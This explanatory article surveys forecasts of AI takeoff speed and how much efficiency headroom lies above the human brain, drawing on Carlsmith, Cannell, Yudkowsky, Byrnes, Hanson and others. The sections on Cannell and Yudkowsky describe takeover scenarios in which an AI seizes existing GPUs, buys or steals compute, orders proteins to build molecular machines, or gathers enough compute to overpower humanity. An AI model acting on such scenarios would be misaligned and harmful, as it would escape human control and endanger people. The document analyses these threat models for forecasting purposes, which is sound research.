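# How headroom above brain-level efficiency affects forecasts of AI takeoff speed

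## What headroom means and why it enters takeoff forecasts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Computers now match people at a growing range of mental work, but training them to do it takes far more energy than a person uses while growing up. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how much of that gap engineers could close, and how much more efficient than the brain machines could then become. Headroom is how many times more efficient a system could become before it reaches a limit. Forecasters usually measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 6 OOMs is a factor of one million.

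Headroom entered AI forecasting through the idea that machines could improve machines. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, trace this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Headroom, the amount of improvement available, limits how far this process can go. Whether it also determines how fast the process goes is disputed.

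### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's fast takeoff very unlikely, because computing power is limited and a new leading model takes about three months to train.

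Such definitions have vague endpoints, since people disagree about what counts as human level or far above it. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The word "slow" is a little misleading, since output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today.

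AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same test to estimates of past world output. It found only two apparent cases in which growth sped up more sharply than in Christiano's slow takeoff. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, when records are sparse. A fast takeoff by this test would therefore have no precedent in recorded economic history after 3000 BC.

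The two measures can give different results. Suppose weak AI systems first double the size of the world economy in four years, and AI then goes from human level to far beyond it in six months. That takeoff is fast by the capability measure but slow by Christiano's. Arguments from headroom mostly concern the capability measure, because they are about how good the systems can become, not how soon the economy uses them.

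### Several things called efficiency

Comparisons between brains and machines usually use the floating-point operation (FLOP) as a common unit. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

Even with a unit in hand, "more efficient" can mean several things. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, an influential statement of the case that the brain is near its limits, lists six kinds, and the takeoff debate turns mainly on these:

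- **Energy per operation** is the number of joules that one elementary step costs.
- **Training efficiency** is how little computation it takes to teach a system a given ability.
- **Inference efficiency** is how little computation, energy or money a trained system needs to do a given task.
- **Data efficiency** is how few examples or observations a system needs in order to learn.
- **Speed** is how long the system takes to produce an answer.

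Measures of efficiency can differ widely in practice. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Machines are already far ahead of the brain in speed, since neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. Cannell argues that the brain's slowness is a sensible tradeoff, because faster switching would use proportionally more energy.

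The distinction between kinds of efficiency explains some of the apparent conflict between published figures. Cannell argues largely from energy per operation, and finds that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the physical limit for a device of its size. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could improve AI training efficiency by around 12 orders of magnitude, which could be true even if Cannell is right.

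### How much computation the brain does

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

Carlsmith's main method starts by counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. An average neuron probably fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, and each firing, or spike, travels to that neuron's synapses. That gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, which brings the total to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. One FLOP covers a simple model in which the spike nudges the receiving neuron by a fixed weight, and 100 FLOP allows for complications.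 A model must also work out when each neuron fires, and Carlsmith budgets 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. Across roughly 1e11 neurons, that comes to the same range.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. (The brain's energy use is much less uncertain. *Brain Efficiency* uses 10 watts and Carlsmith uses 20, a difference that hardly matters on this scale.) The true compute requirement could still fall outside the main range. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron gives about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but far less than 1e13 might be enough because of noise and redundancy among neurons. A separate method, which scales up from artificial networks that do part of the visual cortex's work, gives roughly 1e13 to 3e17.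 This mildly supports the range, though Carlsmith describes some of the inputs as very made-up. Neuroscience offers few ways to check these estimates. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

None of these estimates treats a synaptic event as a FLOP. In a synaptic event, a spike arrives, the synapse may release a chemical messenger, and the voltage of the receiving cell shifts slightly. The process is noisy, and the synapse also stores the strength of the connection and adjusts it with experience. A FLOP is digital arithmetic on two numbers that a chip has fetched from elsewhere. The conversion rate between the two depends on which one is imitating the other. One FLOP may imitate a synaptic event well enough. But a chip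 can multiply two eight-digit numbers in one FLOP, while a person doing it on paper needs minutes, during which more than a quadrillion (1e15) synaptic events occur.

The number of FLOP assigned to each synaptic event can determine whether the brain or a chip looks more efficient. If the brain runs on 20 watts and has 1e14 synaptic events a second, it uses 2e-13 joules per event. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts current chips at about 1e13 FLOP per joule, or 1e-13 joules per FLOP. The chip is therefore twice as efficient as the brain if an event is worth one FLOP, but the brain is 50 times as efficient as the chip if an event is worth 100.

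Carlsmith's estimate is also a sufficient budget, not a minimum. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to replace a steel bridge with a brick one. By studying the old bridge, they can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not whether fewer would work. Similarly, 1e15 FLOP/s may be enough to match a brain, but a cleverer design might need much less. Any such saving is headroom beyond the brain.

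Multiplying this rate by time gives the total computation a person's brain does while growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so at 1e15 FLOP/s the total is 1e24 FLOP. Carlsmith's range implies anything from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses a narrower range for the brain, 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, which gives 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. The term "lifetime anchor", from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, is also used for larger figures. In a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, that anchor is 1e27 or 1e28 FLOP. Those figures estimate the computation needed to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, not the computation done by the brain itself.

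### Effective compute

AI improves through better hardware and better software, and forecasters often combine the two in a single measure called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Epoch AI defines it as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would require if algorithms had not improved. If new training methods reach last year's results with a tenth of the computation, a training run of 1e26 FLOP that uses those methods counts as 1e27 effective FLOP by last year's standard.

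Davidson and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute among three sources. Software includes algorithms, training data and the techniques developers apply after the main training run. Chip technology is the quality of each chip, such as how many operations it performs per second or per joule. Chip production is the number of chips. The three multiply, so with software three times better and five times as many chips, each twice as good, effective compute is 30 times greater. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), the contributions add. In the years before 2025, effective compute for training grew about tenfold a year.

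Producing more chips adds to effective compute without using up headroom, because it does not make any chip or program more efficient. Chip production has its own limits, such as the energy that solar panels on Earth could collect, but these limits do not depend on how efficient the brain is.

### Two kinds of parity, and the sum of two gaps

"AI reaches human level" can describe two events. At capability parity, AI performs a task as well as skilled humans, however much energy or computation it uses. At efficiency parity, it does so with no more energy or computation than a brain uses. In his essay, Cannell refers only to "brain parity" and treats reaching it as a sign that engineers have used up most of the available improvement. That follows for efficiency parity if the brain is near the limit, but not for capability parity, because a developer with enough chips and electricity can match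 human performance with a very wasteful system.

The headroom left when AI first matches humans is therefore the sum of two gaps, one from the AI to the brain and one from the brain to the limit. For training efficiency, in OOMs:

headroom = log₁₀(C_AI ÷ C_brain) + log₁₀(C_brain ÷ C_limit)

C_AI is the compute used to train the first AI that matches top humans, C_brain is the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and C_limit is the least compute any software could need for the same result (the software ceiling expressed as compute). Forethought assumes 1e29 FLOP for C_AI and 1e24 FLOP for C_brain, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It estimates the gap between C_brain and C_limit at 4 to 10 OOMs, with a midpoint of 7. The table compares that midpoint with two hypothetical cases in which evolution has already reached the limit.

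| Case | C_AI | C_brain | C_limit | AI to brain | Brain to limit | Total headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, midpoint | 1e29 | 1e24 | 1e17 | 5 OOMs | 7 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| Brain at the limit, wasteful AI | 1e29 | 1e24 | 1e24 | 5 OOMs | 0 | 5 OOMs |
| Brain at the limit, AI as efficient as the brain | 1e24 | 1e24 | 1e24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the brain is as efficient as possible, yet AI can still become 100,000 times more efficient after it matches human capability. So a proof that the brain is optimal would not, on its own, show that little headroom remains.

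Nobody can measure the limit directly, and Forethought estimates it as a multiple of the brain's efficiency, so errors about the brain affect the total. With a direct measurement they would not, because C_brain cancels when the two terms are added. If a lifetime of learning took 1e26 FLOP instead of 1e24, the first gap would shrink to 3 OOMs and the total to 10, with the 7 OOMs beyond the brain unchanged. The estimate of the first gap also relies on one FLOP in the AI being as useful as one in the brain, which Forethought offers only as a rough guide.

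A calculation in joules avoids having to guess how much computation a synapse is worth. A brain running on 20 watts for 1e9 seconds uses 2e10 joules. A training run of 1e29 FLOP, on chips that manage 1e13 FLOP per joule, uses 1e16 joules, or 500,000 times as much. That is a gap of 5.7 OOMs across hardware and software combined. The size of the training run is still an assumption. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from 1e28 FLOP for an AI that can automate AI research. Their gap up to brain-level efficiency is therefore 4 OOMs, and they allow 6 to 16 OOMs in total. Most of that range comes from the gap beyond the brain, where they admit to a fair amount of guesswork.

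The number of OOMs does not by itself determine how fast takeoff would be. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, 6 to 16 OOMs would take 6 to 16 years, which is a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would require AI's own research to make the same progress in months, and forecasters hold three positions on what headroom implies about that. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical limits, so an AI that matches it will have little left to gain and takeoff will be slow. Davidson and colleagues put the limits many OOMs further out and argue that the extra room gives self-improving AI more time to accelerate, which makes a fast takeoff possible. The third position is that brain efficiency is the wrong measure, because AI could far surpass people by using more chips and more power, regardless of how efficient each operation is.

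## The view that an efficient brain implies a slow takeoff

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, a programmer who runs a marketplace for rented computing power, argues that takeoff would be slow if the brain is already near the practical physical limit of energy efficiency, because even very fast automated researchers would find little left to improve. If the brain instead used a million times more energy than practical physics requires, he reasons, hardware could improve by about six orders of magnitude after machines match the brain. Moore's Law, the long trend towards more and smaller transistors on each chip, would deliver that improvement in perhaps two decades. An intelligence explosion could compress those decades into a much shorter period, which would make takeoff fast.

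In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, or roughly six orders of magnitude. Cannell answered him in two essays, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), which argue that "foom" is possible but unlikely. In this scenario, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and goes from the ability of one human to that of a civilization within days or hours.

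Two decades looks optimistic, because six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings, so energy efficiency would have to double every year. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a rate of one doubling every 2.5 years for 2015, and at that rate the same improvement would take 50 years. The conditional would still hold, but an intelligence explosion would have to compress 50 years of progress rather than 20.

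### What a sudden jump would require

In the second essay, Cannell limits the total intelligence of a system to the smaller of two products:

- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars

Intelligence per FLOP depends on software, while FLOP per joule and FLOP per dollar depend on chips. An AI's intelligence also depends on how much energy and money it can get. To become a thousand times more intelligent in a few days, it would need a combined thousandfold increase in these factors.

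In Cannell's example, which uses deliberately large numbers, matching one person takes 10 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) and 10 kilowatts, and a superintelligence needs the thinking power of 10 billion people. It would therefore need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, more than 20 times the world's electricity output. With hardware a million times better, it would need only 100,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts, the size of a single large data center. Without that headroom, people or machines would first have to build power plants and chip factories, which is why Cannell expects a slow takeoff.

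The example depends heavily on the figure of 10 billion. One commenter thought that the equivalent of 10 million people would be enough to overpower humanity. At the same rates, that would require 100 gigawatts, the output of about 100 large power plants, which could be obtained in a decade but not in a week. Cannell replied that 10 billion was not meant as the minimum for taking over the world, which would probably require fewer.

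### Chips near the end of Moore's Law

If the brain is efficient, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, should become feasible only near the end of Moore's Law, because chips won't approach the brain's efficiency until then. If the brain is very wasteful, AGI would probably arrive well before chip progress slows. Cannell thinks the timing so far favors an efficient brain. Transistors were approaching their minimum size in 2023, yet the brain still used less energy than chips for similar work. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the efficiency limit, chips should have overtaken it long before 2023.

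He judges the brain by Pareto efficiency, a standard that a design meets when improving one of its qualities would make another worse. A computer could therefore still beat the brain in some respects. It might use less energy, for instance, but only by being much larger or more sensitive to noise.

An AI trying to improve quickly could not wait for new chips, since each generation takes months or years to reach production, but it could try to take over existing ones. In 2023 Cannell put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million, enough to perform about 6e26 FLOP in a week. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, and assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times more. At the high end, the next level needs 1e27 FLOP, so a week on all of those GPUs would not be enough. At the low end, Cannell thought the AI might gain three levels in that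 week, though his figures allow only about two and a half. The stock of such chips has since grown well past a million, which makes the calculation less reassuring. Cannell expected such growth to shift his estimates, but he also argued that each year without foom raises the level of ability an AI would need for foom, because people gain more capable AI of their own.

### Why better software might not fill the gap

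Cannell's argument also requires the brain's learning methods to be good, because otherwise better software could in principle supply the missing orders of magnitude on existing chips. Yudkowsky's low opinion of those methods draws heavily on the evolved modularity hypothesis of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which holds that the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolution added one at a time. A competent designer could presumably improve on a mind built that way.

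Cannell instead holds that the brain runs one general learning method, an approximation of Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence). On this view, ability depends mainly on how much computation goes into training. The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, about three times larger and learning for about three times longer. With some minor adjustments, that gives it roughly ten times the training computation, which Cannell thinks was enough to produce language.

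Cannell relies mostly on evidence of convergence. Large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants. AI researchers tried many approaches and settled on neural networks, which improved steadily as developers spent more computation on them. The brain also recognizes objects in 100 milliseconds to a second. Each neural step takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition needs only a dozen to a hundred steps, and Cannell doubts that any method could need far fewer. A dramatically better algorithm would have to be fully general, many orders of magnitude more efficient on today's chips, and missed by both evolution and human researchers.

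This support is weaker than the support for the hardware argument. Researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain, so their search for algorithms was not independent of evolution's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *Brain Efficiency* that evolution could never have found an algorithm that needs a thousand sequential steps to process an image, because neurons are too slow to run it. Cannell replied that parallel methods are generally better once one counts the energy used to move data. But even if ability does grow reliably with computation, a general learning method could still be inefficient, needing a lot of computation for each gain in ability.

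In a footnote, Cannell allows for some software headroom. He writes that he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there", but that developers will probably need much of it just to reach powerful AGI. If so, reaching parity with the brain uses up most of the headroom in software, as it does in hardware.

Humans look like a counterexample, since they became far more capable than other apes without a radically more efficient brain. Cannell attributes this to language, which allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations. He considers that a one-time change, which AI inherits by training on human writing. Several commenters disagreed, suggesting that the ability to copy a trained mind exactly, or to enlarge it after it has learned, could matter as much as language did.

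### Slow clocks and large memories

Machines have a millionfold lead in clock speed, which suggests they might be able to think a million times faster than a person. Cannell estimates how much energy that would take by starting with a brain-like computer that uses 10 watts at 1,000 cycles a second, or 0.01 joules a cycle, and assuming that the energy per cycle stays the same as the clock speeds up. The last column of the table adds the cost of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

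| Clock rate | Speed relative to the brain | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 | 10 W | $0.001 |
| 1 MHz | 1,000 | 10 kW | $1 |
| 1 GHz | 1,000,000 | 10 MW | $1,000 |

If the calculation starts from 100 cycles a second, the rate Cannell uses for the brain elsewhere, the power at 1 MHz and 1 GHz is ten times higher. Either way, a given amount of thinking takes the same amount of energy at every speed. Heat is the more serious problem, because without active cooling a brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would become hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers could spread the machine out, but longer wires use more energy and add delay.

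Cannell argues that running slowly lets the brain have a large memory. A computer with a fixed power supply can move only so much data each second, so it can read a small memory often or a large one rarely. A learner benefits from the large one because it has to store what it has experienced. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 1e15 bits in a lifetime, after compression. By his estimate, the brain's 2e14 synapses hold about 5 bits each, which also comes to 1e15, and he doubts that the match is a coincidence.

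GPUs handle this tradeoff badly because they store data in one place and do arithmetic in another. To run a network as large as the brain, they would have to fetch the strength of every connection at every step. Cannell estimates that this would take about 3 kilojoules a step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. Developers can spread that energy use over many copies of the network by running them at once. One GPU of 2021 could do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. A thousand of them could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies at human speed, together using a megawatt. Adding more GPUs would allow more copies but wouldn't make them run faster. Cannell thinks that a thousandfold speedup will require neuromorphic chips, which store data and compute in the same place, as synapses do.

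Language models provide a rough check on Cannell's speed limit. He equates human thought with about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. By 2025, commercial models commonly produced 50 to 200 tokens a second for each user, and specialized chips ran some large models at more than 1,000. These speeds are 5 to 100 times his human rate, although a token is not a fixed amount of thought. The models also have far fewer connections than a brain, so they do not contradict his claim about brain-sized networks, but they make it less important. Cannell notes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that developers can spend the same training budget on a network 100 times smaller and train it for longer. A smaller network moves less data at each step, so it can run faster. Cannell thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, knew far more than any one person but still lacked much of an expert's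 ability to reason about new problems. His speed limit therefore matters only as long as human-level reasoning requires a network about as large as the brain.

### What Cannell concedes and what he expects

Cannell's limits apply to conventional computers, which erase information as they work. He accepts that reversible computers, which avoid erasure, could in principle use far less energy, but expects them to become practical only after AGI. He also thinks AI will obviously become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power. He estimated that GPT-4 had already taken in more than 100 human lifetimes of data in about three months of training, some 10,000 times faster than a person could.

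He still expects large changes. He calculates that once hardware needs only 10 watts per mind, the world's power supply could support up to a trillion human-level agents, and that the economy would grow at least a hundredfold.

Cannell bases his timing on a model of world output by the economist David Roodman. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he called it the best current model of the near future. Growth in this model speeds up as the economy gets larger, until output becomes infinite on a particular date, which Cannell gave as 2047. The model must fail before then. He expected growth to start looking strange in the late 2020s, neuromorphic chips to become necessary perhaps in the 2030s, and reversible or other exotic computers to arrive right at the end. Such a path would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff because each doubling of output takes less time than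 the one before, though the last few years would still be extremely fast.

Cannell also named developments that would make foom more likely:

- AI that matches the brain with training computation near the low end of his range
- breakthroughs in training one model across many distant computers
- a large increase in the number of GPUs available to rent at short notice
- a faster Moore's Law, where he expected a slower one

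### Whether the two kinds of parity arrive together

Cannell's argument that an efficient brain implies a slow takeoff depends on AI reaching human-level capability and brain-level efficiency at the same time. Byrnes challenged this assumption in his comment. He argued that an AI that reached human level inefficiently could then improve quickly through better code, more training or more chips.

Cannell conceded much of this. He expected early AGI to use about 1 kilowatt per copy, 100 times the 10 watts he estimated for the brain. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per copy, far less than a skilled worker's salary. He wrote that energy is a tight constraint on superintelligence but not on early AGI. His figures therefore leave 2 orders of magnitude of headroom after AI matches human capability, even if the brain is perfectly efficient. The 10 kilowatts per person in his superintelligence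 example would leave 3.

The argument can still hold if the remaining gap closes slowly. Much of the gap comes from moving data between memory and processors, which only new kinds of chips can fix, and those take years to develop and manufacture. Software can improve without that delay. Cannell acknowledged in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that, once nanotechnology is ruled out as a quick source of better computers, the main disagreement is over how much room for improvement remains in software. His evidence on that question is the convergence of brains and neural networks, not the physics of computation.

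The argument is also stronger against a takeoff of days than against one of months. One commenter on the second essay rejected the idea of gaining 4 or more orders of magnitude within days but expected AI systems and human researchers to gain about 2 in 6 to 12 months, mostly from software. If that gain took AI far beyond human level, takeoff would still be fast, even with a brain close to its physical limits.

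## The view that large headroom makes a fast takeoff possible

The case for a fast takeoff usually starts from the belief that evolution left much to improve in the brain. Its oldest version is I. J. Good's 1965 argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

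Good's argument assumes headroom without stating it, because there must be a better design left for each machine to find. Good also assumed that the gains would not shrink from one round to the next, which even very large headroom does not guarantee. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this second assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

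### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) is how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. Yudkowsky compared this process with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in that reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, a number Yudkowsky calls k. A few of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and this delay slowed the reaction so much that the neutron level doubled only every two minutes. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reactor ran for 28 minutes, or about 14 doublings, which would have taken 1.4 seconds at the faster rate.

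If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Suppose that a million units of work improve an AI by the logarithm of that number, which is 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to its next effort, the improvement rises only to 6.000003. The AI barely benefits from its earlier improvement, even though nothing in this example limits its ability. Computer chess gives the idea some support, since a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in its rating. But Yudkowsky noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware.

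He expects k to be well above 1. Human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution does not seem to have faced steeply rising difficulty. He admits that this argument is very oversimplified. People have also reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do both. But the evolutionary evidence is indirect, because a problem that got no harder for natural selection might still get harder for engineers.

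In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI first rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on existing computers, neither of which requires a new chip factory. By the time those improvements run out, it can design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build molecular machines that make faster computers. The scenario therefore requires enough headroom in software and existing chips for the AI to become capable of building those machines. Otherwise, the AI would have to wait for factories, as Cannell expects.

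### Why the brain might be wasteful

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that there is plenty of room above brain-level efficiency. Much of the piece is an imagined conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 1e13 operations a second and forecast human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Yudkowsky replies that the computation an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence. He is confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses.

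Part of the argument concerns energy. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, because a neuron must pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of its membrane after each spike. He contrasts it with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel. That enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. Cannell rejects the comparison in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, arguing that a synapse does far more than a simple switch.

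General intelligence evolved much more recently than neurons, and Yudkowsky expects its software to be even cruder, with less than 1% of the possible efficiency. That would leave more than 2 OOMs to gain on the same hardware. He also points out that a fast processor can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, while 1,000 slow processors often cannot speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Because neurons are so slow, some tasks that take a chip little computation must take a brain a great deal. These are good reasons to doubt that the brain is optimal for every task, but they do not show how far from optimal it is. The 1% is Yudkowsky's judgment, not a calculated figure.

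The essay uses headroom mainly to argue against forecasts of when AI will arrive, but one exchange it recounts concerns takeoff speed. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023 and be ten billion times more powerful by 2049, an improvement of 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain in 26 years. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk, around 2004, why Moore's Law would keep to its old pace once AIs could think thousands of times faster than human chip designers. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research was what would keep Moore's Law on track.

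### An undiscovered learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a sharp takeoff even if AI never improves itself. He thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units that seem to run more or less one learning algorithm. The design must be fairly simple, since it fits in the genome. It changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

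Byrnes guesses that someone who found this algorithm could train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computation used to train the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so the new system would take about 2e22. That is near the low end of the range that Carlsmith's estimates imply for a human lifetime, so Byrnes's forecast does not require software to beat the brain's training efficiency by much, if at all. The headroom it depends on is the gap between today's AI and the brain, most of which he thinks a single discovery would close.

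Byrnes thinks the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of these systems at human speed, because developers built up that stock for much less efficient ones. The systems could then pass human ability by using larger networks, running faster, and making copies that pool what they learn. He expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time, to turn an approach that looks irrelevant into a superintelligent one. *AI 2027*, a forecast of fast takeoff through language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step.

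The weak point of this view is that nobody has found the algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years and then bring a sudden leap, although wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin arguably did. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Language models might also find the algorithm before people do. Byrnes expects them to be only ordinary research tools, like a search engine, but he adds that it hardly matters who finds the algorithm, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

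An AI that surpasses people might also have more in common with language models than Byrnes expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning too. If so, developers might build AGI by modifying systems they already have, and the jump in efficiency could be smaller.

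### A ceiling far above the brain

The argument in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on self-improvement and requires more headroom than Byrnes's does. They estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, the same gap of 5 orders of magnitude that Forethought assumes. This estimate depends on a projection for GPT-6, which did not yet exist, and on the assumption that GPT-6 would be as capable as a person. They place the ceiling on efficiency well above the brain's level, partly because a brain cannot reuse one learned connection in many places, as artificial networks can, and partly because people see far too little data in a lifetime to make the best use of a network as large as the brain.

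In their two scenarios for the next decade, training algorithms become 1,000 times more efficient without a feedback loop, and a billion times more efficient if AI improves its own software. From a starting point 100,000 times less efficient than the brain, a billionfold gain would make them 10,000 times more efficient than the brain. If the brain were already at the ceiling, software progress would stop a factor of 10,000 short of the second scenario.

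MacAskill and Moorhouse say the gain also requires each doubling of research input to at least double the output, over many doublings. Their example of a loop that failed is the photocopier. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were designing the next copier. But it helped so little that the effect died out almost at once, even though there was still plenty of room for better copiers. For AI, they give roughly even odds that the loop would accelerate progress.

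### Why room alone does not make the climb fast

A large improvement from efficiency gains alone does require large headroom. Improving efficiency by 10 orders of magnitude takes about 33 doublings, and research can't deliver them all if the ceiling is only 3 orders of magnitude away. The total time depends on how the time per doubling changes along the way. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

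| Each doubling takes | Time for 3 OOMs | Time for 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| the same time | 10 years | 33 years |
| 20% more time than the last | 26 years | about 2,000 years |

In the first row, the last 7 OOMs take only about six months. With 3 OOMs of headroom, progress would speed up for a few years and then stop just before those six months, so a fast takeoff here requires a more distant ceiling. In the last row, the distant ceiling makes no practical difference because progress would not get near it.

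The philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He writes that accelerating growth may last only a short time before it nears an upper limit, yet cover many orders of magnitude if the limit is far away. How quickly growth nears the limit depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes. Training a new model or making a new chip takes time even when the limit is far away.

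### Large headroom with gradual change

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that takeoff would be more gradual, including in an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. In Yudkowsky's summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, the world economy is already a large system of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially without exploding. On this account, any single AI would contribute little compared with billions of people. The first AIs would also be expensive and do only a small share of the world's mental work, and growth would speed up as they became cheaper.

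Gradual change in this sense can still become very fast. Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson expects this growth to come from the whole economy, without a sudden break. Yudkowsky answers that past growth is a poor guide because the people who produced it could not redesign their own brains.

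According to *Foom & Doom 1*, Paul Christiano objects that developers would use advantages such as speed, scale and copying before AI reached human level, to make up for whatever it still did badly. By the time AI matched people, much of the available improvement would already be in use, and the world would have changed a great deal. Byrnes replies that progress can be smooth only if some slow-to-remove obstacle lets an AI look impressive while keeping it from superintelligence, and he cannot think of one.

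In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the algorithm's inefficiency would be the obstacle. The first useful version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, so it would run in a large data center. Developers could combine it with language models and sell the result while they worked on making the algorithm more efficient. He expects that developers would have used a much larger cluster to train a system able to automate big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

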